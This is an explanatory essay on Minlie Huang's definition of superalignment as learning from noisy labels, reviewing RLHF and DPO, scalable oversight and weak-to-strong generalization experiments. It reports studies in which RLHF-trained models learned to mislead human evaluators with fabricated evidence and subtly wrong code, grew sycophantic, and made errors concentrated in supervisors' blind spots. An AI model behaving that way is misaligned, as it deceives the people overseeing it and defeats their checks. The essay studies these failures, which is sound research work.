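# Minlie Huang on superalignment and weak-to-strong methods

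## What Huang means by superalignment

Superalignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act as people intend when it is more capable than the people who supervise it. Ordinary alignment training depends on human judgement. People write good answers for a language model to imitate, or compare two of its answers and pick the better one, and an algorithm adjusts the model to match. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Minlie Huang, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that people can no longer do this on the hardest tasks, and that alignment needs training methods that still work when the supervisors are sometimes wrong.

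OpenAI coined the term "superalignment" in 2023, the same year it formed its Superalignment team. Collin Burns previewed the team's early work in the talk *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Huang came to the subject from language generation and dialogue. Huang leads the Conversational AI (CoAI) group at Tsinghua, whose *Research Interests* page lists topics including question answering, story generation and sentiment analysis.

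Huang has made few public statements on superalignment, and they are close together in time. In 2024 Huang gave a keynote at a workshop on knowledge-augmented language processing, part of that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The abstract, *The super alignment of large language models*, includes the line "the more intelligent AI is, the more dangerous it is". It lists alignment algorithms, automated attacks on models, and "a conceptual framework for auto refinement" as topics. On 27 November 2024 Huang spoke at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). In the abstract for that seminar, HKUST's *The super alignment of super intelligence with large language models* (2024), the framework is described as one "for superalignment", and Huang promises to define the word.

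The definition appeared in a December 2024 position paper, *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, which Huang wrote with Yingkang Wang, Shiyao Cui, Pei Ke and Jie Tang. *Science China Information Sciences* published the paper in 2025 (volume 68, issue 6), according to the *Minlie Huang* entry on the bibliography site dblp.

Both talks also covered "training-free model extrapolation", which probably refers to the method in *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper Huang co-authored. The method makes a new model by pushing the weights further in the direction that alignment training had already moved them. Huang's other later work is on narrower questions, so the position paper is the statement to judge. ML Anthology's *Huang, Minlie* page lists three papers at the 2026 ICLR conference, on factual reliability in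 reasoning models, the theft of fine-tuning data, and a method of policy optimization. Huang also contributed to the Singapore Conference on AI in April 2025, but the conference's biography, *Minlie Huang* (SCAI, 2025), does not mention superalignment.

### Where the labels enter

Huang and colleagues build up to their definition by way of the training methods already in use. A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Nobody labels this text. Human judgement enters at the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from pairs of a query and a good answer:

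$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sft}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{data}} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the query and $y$ is the target answer, which is $T$ tokens long. $y_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $y_{<i}$ is the tokens before it. $P_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, gives to that token. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over query-answer pairs from the training data $P_{data}$. Training can lower the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sft}}$ only by giving more probability to the target tokens. The hidden assumption, as Huang and colleagues put it, is that each of those tokens is a "golden target". If an annotator's answer contains a mistake, training makes the model more likely to reproduce it.

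Fine-tuning shows the model only good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also uses bad ones. For each query, annotators mark one response as the winner, $y_w$, and another as the loser, $y_l$. Developers fit a reward function $r(x,y)$ to these choices, so that it gives a score to any response, and then train the model to score well:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RLHF}} = -\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{data}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_\theta(y\mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big(P_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,P_{\text{sft}}(y\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

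$P_{\text{sft}}$ is the model after fine-tuning. The KL divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the new model differs from $P_{\text{sft}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. This time the preference data are assumed to be perfect and to yield a perfect reward function.

A small error in the reward function can have a large effect on the trained model. The objective has a known exact solution, in which the probability of an answer is proportional to $P_{\text{sft}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If the fine-tuned model gives two equally good answers equally often, but the reward function overrates one of them by 0.5, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 the fully trained model produces the overrated answer about 148 times as often as the other ($e^5 \approx 148$). The KL term limits the damage, but it doesn't measure which answer is better.

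Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same exact solution and uses it to skip the reward function, training straight on the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim P_{data}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{P_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

$P_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the fine-tuned one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training raises the winner's probability relative to the reference and lowers the loser's. Huang and colleagues state the perfect-data assumption for fine-tuning and RLHF but don't repeat it for DPO. It plainly applies there too, because if the annotator swapped the two answers by mistake, the formula trains the model to favor the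 worse one.

### The definition

Huang and colleagues give two reasons why the assumption fails. Some tasks, such as olympiad-level programming, are so complex that even experts cannot annotate them reliably. And once a model is smarter than the experts, they cannot find the flaws in its response or tell which of two responses is better. Huang and colleagues therefore define superalignment as designing effective and efficient alignment algorithms that "learn from noisy-labeled data" in a scalable way under these two conditions. The data can be single answers, as in fine-tuning, or pairs, as in RLHF and DPO.

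The paper doesn't formally define "scalable", but its introduction shows the intended meaning. AI models provide most of the feedback, and human experts supervise a small proportion of cases. The paper implements this with a loop of attacker, learner and critic models.

Huang's definition is much narrower than OpenAI's. OpenAI's *The research problem* describes superalignment as the problem of how to "steer and control AI systems much smarter than us", and gives the example of a future system that proposes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented. Huang's version is also nearer in time. In the HKUST abstract, "super intelligence" means human-level ability or better, and Huang says we already see it everywhere. The position paper also discusses future systems that beat people in nearly all domains and improve themselves, but the definition applies to any single task on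 which the model has overtaken its annotators, which by late 2026 includes a lot of mathematics and programming.

This narrowing lets researchers borrow methods from machine learning's long-standing work on noisy labels. A university group can also run experiments on the problem today by corrupting some labels and measuring what a model learns. Huang and colleagues warn that learning from noisy labels is harder with language models, because errors can occur in a token, a span or a whole response, and generating text is more complicated than choosing a category.

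This definition covers only problems with labels. A model could learn its training labels perfectly and then behave differently once people rely on it. Most people would call this a failure of superalignment, even though no label was wrong and there was no noise to overcome. Huang and colleagues are aware of such cases. They list evaluation as a separate research problem, and their future directions include deliberate deception and the manipulation of people's beliefs, which they call "high-order" safety problems. But these topics do not follow from their definition.

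### What counts as noise

A lot hangs on the word "noisy", which the paper leaves undefined. Suppose that three people label each question right or wrong, that each of them is correct 70% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The majority is correct when all three are right or when exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3\times 0.7^2\times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

So the vote raises accuracy from 70% to 78.4%, and more labellers raise it further. But if all three learned the subject from the same flawed textbook and get exactly the same questions wrong, they always vote together, and the majority is still only 70% accurate. Real panels probably fall somewhere in between. The last column below is for labellers who all get the same 20% of questions wrong and err independently on 12.5% of the rest, which again makes each of them 70% accurate.

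| Labellers | Independent errors | Identical errors | Shared blind spot on 20% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 70% | 76.6% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 70% | 79.9% |

In the last column, the figure never rises above 80%, however many labellers there are. One labeller's error rate alone is not enough to tell the three columns apart.

Much the same happens in DPO. If annotators randomly swap winner and loser in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of similar pairs, the average loss is lowest when the $\sigma(\cdot)$ term equals $1-\varepsilon$. At 30% swaps that is 0.7, so the model still favours the better answer, but less strongly than it should. But if annotators always choose wrongly on one kind of question, $\varepsilon$ is 1 for that kind, and training pushes the model towards the worse answer for as long as it continues. RLHF adds a further danger because the model generates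 its own answers and training reinforces those that score well, so a rare flaw in the reward function can produce a common behaviour.

Some later work distinguishes these kinds of error. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), on using weaker models to criticise stronger ones, refers to supervision that is "noisy, incomplete, or systematically wrong", and seems to treat these as three separate problems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI agents doing alignment research could produce work that looks compelling but contains undetected systematic errors, even when the agents are not trying to sabotage anything.

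Errors that follow a known pattern, on the other hand, can do little harm. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with multiple-choice questions too broad for any one expert, where each expert can at best rule out an option in their own field. If there are $K$ options and the ruled-out one is picked uniformly at random from the wrong ones, an AI system that answers wrongly will choose it with probability $1/(K-1)$, and one that answers correctly never will. The system's accuracy is therefore $1-(K-1)q$, where $q$ is how often its answer matches the ruled-out option. With four options and a match rate of 10%, the system is right 70% of the time, and calculating this doesn't require anyone to know the correct answers. But the formula depends on the ruled-out option being picked uniformly. If experts rule out only obviously wrong options and the system errs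 only by choosing plausible ones, $q$ is zero and the formula gives an accuracy of 100% despite the system's errors.

I think Huang's "noise" is best read as including shared and exploitable errors, although the word and the literature the paper points to suggest mostly random ones. The argument concerns flaws too subtle for any human expert to see, which all the experts will therefore miss. If "noise" excluded such errors, the definition would leave out the cases that motivate it. But including them makes the problem much harder than the phrase "learning from noisy labels" suggests, because no algorithm can recover, from the labels alone, something that the labels consistently get wrong. The correction has to come from somewhere else, such as knowledge the strong model already has, a compiler or proof checker, or help that lets people see the flaw.

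### Competence, conformity and whose values

Two other position papers, both from 2025, have a different emphasis. In *Research on Superalignment Should Advance Now*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2025) want developers to optimise task competence and conformity to human values in parallel. They also discuss noisy labels, including the risk that a model fits its supervisor's mistakes and that mistakes accumulate over time. Their account distinguishes competence from conformity, a distinction that Huang's definition blurs. A better method for learning from flawed labels on mathematics problems would count as progress under Huang's definition, but it might make a model more capable without making it safer. Treating conformity as a separate target would at least make that gap visible.

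Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Superalignment*, depart much further from Huang. They doubt that scalable oversight or weak-to-strong methods will be adequate for a superintelligence. They call supervisors' signals "the ceiling of alignment", whereas Huang's programme needs the learner to surpass its supervisors. They would keep external oversight, with people making the final decisions, and add what they call intrinsic alignment, in which a system with self-awareness and empathy works out what people want and cares about their well-being. In the long run they expect humans and AI to revise their values together, which they call "co-alignment".

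This doesn't seem to escape the labelling problem, because someone has to judge whether a system's empathy is real. Zeng and colleagues themselves point out that a good understanding of other minds is just as useful for deceiving them. They do have a point about the target, though, because a noisy label departs from some true label, and if human values differ between societies and change over time, there may be no single true label.

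Huang and colleagues run into this problem at the end of their paper, where they call for models aligned with the values of many cultures, regions and countries at once. They criticize existing work for mostly taking a single perspective, and propose multi-objective optimization, which means training on several goals simultaneously. They add that values, social norms and safety are connected and mean different things in different places. They offer no algorithm, and the definition doesn't obviously help. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer one answer to a question about family duties and 40% prefer another, because they come from countries with different norms. DPO on the pooled data will treat this exactly like a 40% error rate, and the model will learn to favour the majority's answer everywhere. Telling the model which country the user is in would separate the two groups, but when one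 answer has to serve both, somebody still has to choose how much weight each group gets.

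## Why human judgement becomes unreliable and how it can be helped

Huang and colleagues' definition has two conditions: some tasks are too hard for experts to label, and some models are better than the experts. They argue that supervised fine-tuning and RLHF depend on those experts' judgements, so these methods stop scaling once tasks are hard enough or models strong enough.

In December 2024, the claim that models beat experts rested mostly on benchmark scores. By late 2026, it is clearly true in parts of mathematics. In *Mathematics and AI*, the Oxford computer scientist Leslie Ann Goldberg (2026) writes that models already solve some major problems better than most mathematicians, and that a single prompt is now enough to solve some problems Goldberg had tried and failed to solve.

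Huang's premises are about human ability, but experts also run out of time. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call this pollution and expect that people will not be able to keep up with sorting good results from bad. Their essay is a polemic, but an expert who could judge any one of these proofs still does not have time to judge hundreds.

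People may still be able to check the work. They can check a finished sudoku that they couldn't have solved, and a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step of a proof that no expert has read. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, El Louadi (2026) examined ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026 with Lean proofs. The proofs total 20.6 MB. People still have to read the formal statements to see whether each theorem means what it should, but these total only 55.6 KB, about one part in 380. Even so, the statements contain 218 custom definitions, and four weeks after publication experts still disagreed about whether one of the ten results meant what it was claimed to mean.

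No proof checker exists for most of what alignment training covers, such as advice, summaries and long reports. For these tasks, the argument depends on how well people judge the output and on what happens when a model trains on their mistakes.

### Training a model to convince people

Huang's group ran an experiment on this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which Huang co-authored. The paper distinguishes three rewards: whether an answer is correct, whether a person approves it, and the score it gets from an automatic stand-in for that person. RLHF optimizes the stand-in's score. If the stand-in shares people's weaknesses, training could raise their approval without improving the answers.

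They tried this on two tasks with models of 7 billion parameters. The first used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. For each question, the team kept the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and a Llama 2 model picked one and argued for it. The second used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each (a unit test runs the program on one input and checks the output). A DeepSeek-Coder model wrote the programs.

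For QuALITY the team used two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts about such arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of two chatbots. For APPS the team rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This was close to how people checked programs in a pilot study, where evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63).

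Thirty-five freelancers then judged the QuALITY answers, with the passage available and three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. None of the evaluators knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

| Setup | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
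| QuALITY, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. It rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 on APPS, while correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

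The evaluators worked at least as hard after RLHF, spending slightly longer on each program (558 seconds, up from 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the programs had fewer helper functions and were harder to read, so the evaluators relied on their tests. One wrong program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. On QuALITY, the trained model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and no longer changed position halfway through an argument.

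In a comparison run, the team used a correct reward, which the model received only if its answer was right or its program passed every test. Evaluators judged 160 of the original 250 questions. This time correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less. On QuALITY, people often chose "unsure", since the reward did not favour convincing explanations. So the problem came from errors in the reward, and Huang's argument depends on this.

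The models were small even for 2024, and the judges had three minutes for a 5,000-token passage that takes around 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The team didn't test stronger or weaker evaluators, or feedback more detailed than right or wrong.

### What later work has changed

The QuALITY half of the experiment has a more serious problem. In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training code had cut each story to about 480 tokens. By GPT-4o's count, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer, so the model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The reward model was given none of the story, so it had no way to tell whether an answer was correct.

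Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. With the general reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed at around 50%. When they cut the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain on APPS, where the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. The original authors told them that limited information was part of the design, because real judges also lack time to check, but the original paper doesn't mention this.

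The criticism seems right about ordinary RLHF, and the QuALITY figures are poor evidence of what a competent developer would see. But Huang worries about a model that knows the answer when its judge doesn't. In the original runs, both the model and its judge usually lacked the necessary part of the story, and in the corrected run both had all of it. The closest test would give the story to the model but not to the reward model, and neither team ran it.

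Other work supports the general claim. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect evaluator rating to more than 80%, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reviews research on sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth, and notes that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering to be reliable.

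Developers can reduce a fault such as sycophancy once they know about it. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has the same base weights as Llama 3.1 70B but newer post-training, and its sycophancy rate is about a tenth as high, according to *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026). The internal components involved in sycophancy and in lying overlap about as much in both models, so the newer training may have suppressed the behaviour without removing its cause.

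### Harms that don't show in the text

Sycophancy is fairly easy to spot if someone looks for it. "Low-order" problems, such as discrimination, privacy violations and misinformation, leave clues on the surface of the text. Huang and colleagues want researchers to study the "high-order" problems of deception and manipulation, which are subtler and more indirect and take long-term evaluation to find. They also warn of unknown risks in specialized fields, for example biological threats.

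High-order problems are hard for RLHF even with perfect annotators, because the reward function scores one response to one query. Suppose a chatbot describes one company's products a little too favourably in each of 200 conversations with the same person. An annotator could reasonably approve every answer, since the manipulation is only visible across the conversations.

The boundary between the two categories is less clear than their names suggest. Misinformation is on the low-order list, yet the evaluators in the QuALITY experiment missed made-up statistics. A surgeon would easily spot a false claim about surgery that most other people would miss. No one showed that the model in the experiment meant to deceive with its misleading answers, so a search for deliberate deception could miss them. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It did little better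 than guessing (50%) on the RLHF-trained programming model, although a similar detector had scored 99.3% on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### Three ways to help the judges

Huang and colleagues' remedy for weak judges is scalable oversight, and they sort the existing proposals into three types.

Decomposition splits a hard task into parts that people can judge. Iterated amplification, for example, builds the training signal for a hard task by combining solutions to easier subtasks.

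With AI feedback, people write principles and a model does most of the judging. Anthropic trains a preference model on these judgements, which then supplies the reward in reinforcement learning. This is much cheaper than human labelling, but if one model makes all the judgements, they share its systematic errors.

In debate, AI systems argue for different answers, and a person sets the rules and picks the winner. This only works if true answers are easier to defend to that person than false ones.

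Huang's group has tested decomposition. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, had GPT-4 write programs and then split them into smaller functions, while checking that the split version still gave the same outputs, bugs included. They scored a decomposed program $A_d$ by how much it helped the person repairing it:

$$\eta(A_d)=\int_0^T \mathrm{eval}(A_d^t)\,dt$$

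$A_d^t$ is the program after a person has worked on it for time $t$, $\mathrm{eval}$ is the share of test cases it passes, and $T$ is the length of the session. If a repair takes a program from 0% to 80% ten minutes into an hour-long session and nothing changes afterwards, the score is $0.8\times 50=40$. If the same repair comes after 40 minutes, the score is $0.8\times 20=16$. GPT-4 was given five pairs of better and worse decompositions with people's comments, and used them to criticize, rewrite and rank new ones.

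Thirty programmers, eleven of them experts (including six olympiad medallists), took part for a total of 177 hours. The test set was 30 problems that GPT-4 had got wrong. Non-experts fully repaired 30.0% of the programs without help and 63.3% with decomposition, while experts went from 56.7% to 90.0%. With decomposition, non-experts also reached a 68% pass rate on test cases in 12 minutes instead of 40. Assisted non-experts matched unassisted experts, but the difference between them, 19 programs against 17, is too small to show that the non-experts did better.

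People did no better than chance at predicting which of two decompositions would be more useful to them. They were right 49.5% of the time, while GPT-4 with examples was right 78.1% of the time. A developer who trained an assistant on people's first impressions of its help would therefore learn almost nothing about whether it helps.

These are large gains, but everyone was repairing a program that was in fact wrong. Evaluators in the RLHF experiment failed at a different task, deciding whether a program was wrong at all. Wen and colleagues also say they didn't test the subtle errors that people overlook. Since the misleading programs had fewer helper functions, splitting those programs up might well expose some of their bugs, but neither paper tests this.

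### Do the remedies work when the model is wrong?

Another proposal is to have people judge critiques instead of answers. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen (a different Wen), Lou and colleagues (2025) suggest that a critique of a critique is easier to write than the critique itself. In their protocol, a critic compares two answers and gives a verdict, the next critic compares two such critiques, and so on. They tested it with 32 graduates and five sets of 64 exam questions. On school mathematics, people answering alone scored 66.3%, critics 82.5%, and critics of critiques 90.6%.

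Much of this gain comes from using more people. A majority vote among critics, with about the same total effort, scores 86.6% on the mathematics questions. Across the five sets, critiques of critiques beat majority voting by between 0 and 4 points, and one question is worth 1.6 points.

The results with AI are more relevant to Huang. On questions where Qwen2.5 models did better than the participants, people who reviewed the models' answers or critiques usually scored higher than the output they reviewed, by up to 8.6 points. A further level of critique lowered human accuracy in three of the four settings. But Wen, Lou and colleagues left out questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, and oversight matters most on the ones it always got wrong. In their tests of models critiquing themselves, Qwen2.5 14B found the right answer 55.5% of the time when one of the two answers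 it was shown was right, and 1.1% of the time when both were wrong.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people who knew that a model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". In the first study, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the model, which was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. Showing people arguments for both sides, much like a one-round debate, didn't improve accuracy overall, but in an exploratory analysis it helped where the model was wrong.

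In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half of them also got the model's suggestions about what to look up. This group scored 73% and the other half scored 74%. After their research, people were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Ten people who never saw the model's answers also scored 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers.

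These results are compatible with the decomposition study, because the two papers measure people against different baselines. In the decomposition study, GPT-4 had failed every programming problem, so a person who accepted its programs unchanged would have scored zero, and any successful repair was a gain. Recchia and colleagues compare people with a model that is usually right, so a person can improve on it only by noticing its errors. The second comparison is closer to the future Huang describes, but it covers only simple forms of help, so it provides little evidence about longer debates.

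Help is more promising when it gives people something they can check for themselves. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger describes colleagues who now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them. Gehrunger also gives figures for counterexamples found in mathematics preprints. Of 656 papers from before August 2026, 6.0% had an error serious enough that a central claim needed reworking, compared with 1.5% of 137 papers from August and September. The two groups contain different papers, so AI review may not fully explain the drop. A mathematician can work through a counterexample without trusting the model that found it, but someone nudged by a chatbot over 200 conversations has no obvious equivalent check.

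## Training a strong model with a weaker supervisor

Decomposition, debate and critiques are all ways to improve the judge. Weak-to-strong methods leave the judge as it is and train the model on the judge's flawed labels, in the hope that the model will outperform the judge. Huang and colleagues put this first on their list of research problems.

### OpenAI's experiment

Nobody can yet run a full experiment in which people supervise a model that is better than them at nearly everything. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI therefore used a small model in place of the people. Their 2023 paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describes three steps for each task:

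1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct answers and had it label new examples. This model is the weak supervisor, and its labels include its mistakes.
2. They fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. They fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels instead, to see how well it could have done. This is the ceiling.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR):

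$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is $15/30$, or 50%. It is zero if the student only matches its supervisor, and negative if the student does worse.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The team tested them on yes-or-no versions of 22 language datasets, on chess puzzles, and on the preference data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

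| Task | PGR with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors; often over 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss: from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; up to 40% or more when the gap was small | Bootstrapping |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the responses: 10 to 20 points more |

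The confidence loss adds a training term that makes the student more confident in its own predictions, even where they contradict the supervisor's. In bootstrapping, the small model supervises a slightly larger one, which then supervises a larger one still. For reward modelling, the team first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without any data on which responses people preferred. None of these methods worked in every setting.

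A student can beat its supervisor because pretraining has already taught it much of what it needs. If a large model can already recognize an angry review, it may need only a few thousand mostly correct labels to learn that the task is about sentiment. The supervisor's mistakes are harder to learn, and larger students copied fewer of them. But the student keeps this advantage only if training stops in time. Burns and colleagues point out that a student with unlimited training data would learn to imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data.

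The poor result on reward modelling matters most for Huang's argument, since RLHF depends on a reward model. The result may also be too favourable, because the team measured only how accurately the reward models predicted preferences. They didn't train a chatbot to score well on them, and a chatbot trained that way can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes.

The team also gave two reasons why the set-up may be too easy. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so they could learn to give the answer a person would give instead of the best answer they have. Second, the pretraining data contained human-level work on many of these tasks, but it may contain no examples of superhuman work. To partly check the second problem, the team used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise a model that had never seen classification labels. The student still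 did much better than AlexNet.

### Huang's three questions

Huang and colleagues call this work "still very preliminary", but they accept that a strong model can solve hard problems on which its supervisor gives flawed labels. They mention only the language tasks, where GPT-4 supervised by a GPT-2-level model typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The reward-modelling result would have been a better reason for caution.

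They ask which information from a weak supervisor is useful, how a student can learn robustly from wrong labels, and whether several specialized weak models could teach one strong model. Other groups have since published work on all three questions.

A supervisor that can't solve a problem may still suggest what to check. Jin, Li and colleagues tested this in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*. A strong model answered a question, a weak model criticized the answer, and the strong model revised it. On 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the strong model's score rose from 71.7% to 75.0%, or two more problems. The critic could solve only 40% of the problems by itself. With another pair of models, the score rose from 50.5% to 52.0% on graduate-level science questions and from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following instructions.

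The last gain may have little to do with the content of the critiques. When the strong model had 16 attempts and needed only one success, it passed 77.8% of the instruction tests without critiques and 90.8% with them. It still passed 88.0% when the team deliberately reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. Much of the benefit may come from a second try, but no comparison tested this by having the model revise its answer without a critique. The content clearly mattered more on the science questions, where bad critiques lowered the score to 83.3%, slightly below the 83.8% without critiques, while ordinary ones raised it to 90.4%.

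Jin and colleagues also trained the strong model to answer without a critique as it would have answered with a helpful one. Average accuracy on held-out science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the last round. They chose the training critiques by checking whether each one had led to a correct revised answer. This requires knowing the correct answer, so the experiment shows that weak critiques can be useful, but not how to identify the useful ones when nobody can grade the answers.

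In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) filtered the supervisor's labels by consistency to limit the effect of wrong ones. The supervisor answered each mathematics question ten times. If its most common answer appeared often enough, the team kept the question and trained the student on that answer.

This filter removes many wrong labels, but it also removes hard questions. On one dataset, stricter filtering reduced the average difficulty from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale and cut the share of questions on counting and probability from 10.8% to 4.3%. So the team added a second stage in which the trained student answered the discarded questions about ten times each. They added its consistent answers to the first set and trained the original strong model again on the combined set.

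When Llama 3 8B supervised Llama 3 70B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 75.2% with plain training to 80.3% after the first stage and 81.5% after the second. The PGR rose from 7% to 99% and then 121%. A PGR can exceed 100% because the "ceiling" is only the score from one particular way of training on correct answers. The figures imply a supervisor at about 74.8% and a ceiling of about 80.4%, so each point of accuracy adds 18 points of PGR. For a DeepSeek pair with a much wider gap, the PGR rose from 51% to 90%.

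The method works well on mathematics, but it uses consistency as a proxy for correctness. If the supervisor makes the same mistake all ten times, the filter rates the wrong answer as highly reliable. The best cut-off also varied a lot between tasks, and Shi and colleagues leave setting it automatically to future work. Without correct answers to test against, a developer wouldn't know which cut-off to choose.

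**Combining supervisors.** In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) studied supervisors who label unfamiliar material, such as a radiologist reading scans from a new machine. They tested plain weak-to-strong training on images corrupted in 19 ways that the supervisor hadn't been trained on. For 11 of the 19, the student ended up worse than its supervisor.

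Their method, RAVEN, trains the student on a weighted average of several supervisors' predictions. It starts with only the examples on which all the supervisors agree, and weights the supervisors equally. It then alternates between updating the student and updating the supervisors' weights, giving more weight to supervisors whose predictions better match the student's. The most accurate supervisor usually ended up with the highest weight, even though the method never used the correct labels.

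Across three image datasets, RAVEN with three supervisors had an average PGR of 16.1%, compared with 10.4% for a simple average of the supervisors and 1.8% for a single supervisor. That is a 55% relative improvement over the simple average, but RAVEN's accuracy was 51.5%, compared with 49.7% for the simple average and a ceiling of 81.2%. In a test closer to alignment, supervisors trained to judge helpfulness had to judge harmlessness. With GPT-4o as the judge, the student's answers won 64.0% of comparisons when it was trained with RAVEN and 61.4% when it was trained with one supervisor, and the ceiling was 67.0%.

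Huang asked about *specialized* supervisors, but these supervisors were copies of one model trained from different random starting points. Another test came closer by using image models trained on data from different cameras, hospitals or periods. In that test, RAVEN's PGR was 10.5%, compared with 7.8% for the next best method. Neither test covers errors that all the supervisors share. If all three give the same wrong answer, RAVEN treats it as an easy example and trains on it first.

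### Mistakes in the supervisor's blind spot

In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) worried that a student might behave well on everything its supervisor understands and badly elsewhere, which a good average score can hide. They had weak models teach strong ones to prefer harmless responses, then repeated the training with a competing goal. In one version that goal was helpfulness, and in another they directly rewarded the student for harmful choices.

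The competing goal made the student get some examples wrong that it had previously got right. The "deception score" is the share of these new mistakes that fall in the supervisor's blind spot. An example is in the blind spot if a strong model trained on correct labels is at least 75% confident in the right answer and the supervisor isn't.

In the reward-modelling tests, all the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some were above 0.5 when the supervisor was the smallest GPT-2. The scores rose as the gap between supervisor and student grew. This pattern also appeared when the student was trained only on which response the supervisor preferred, without the supervisor's confidence.

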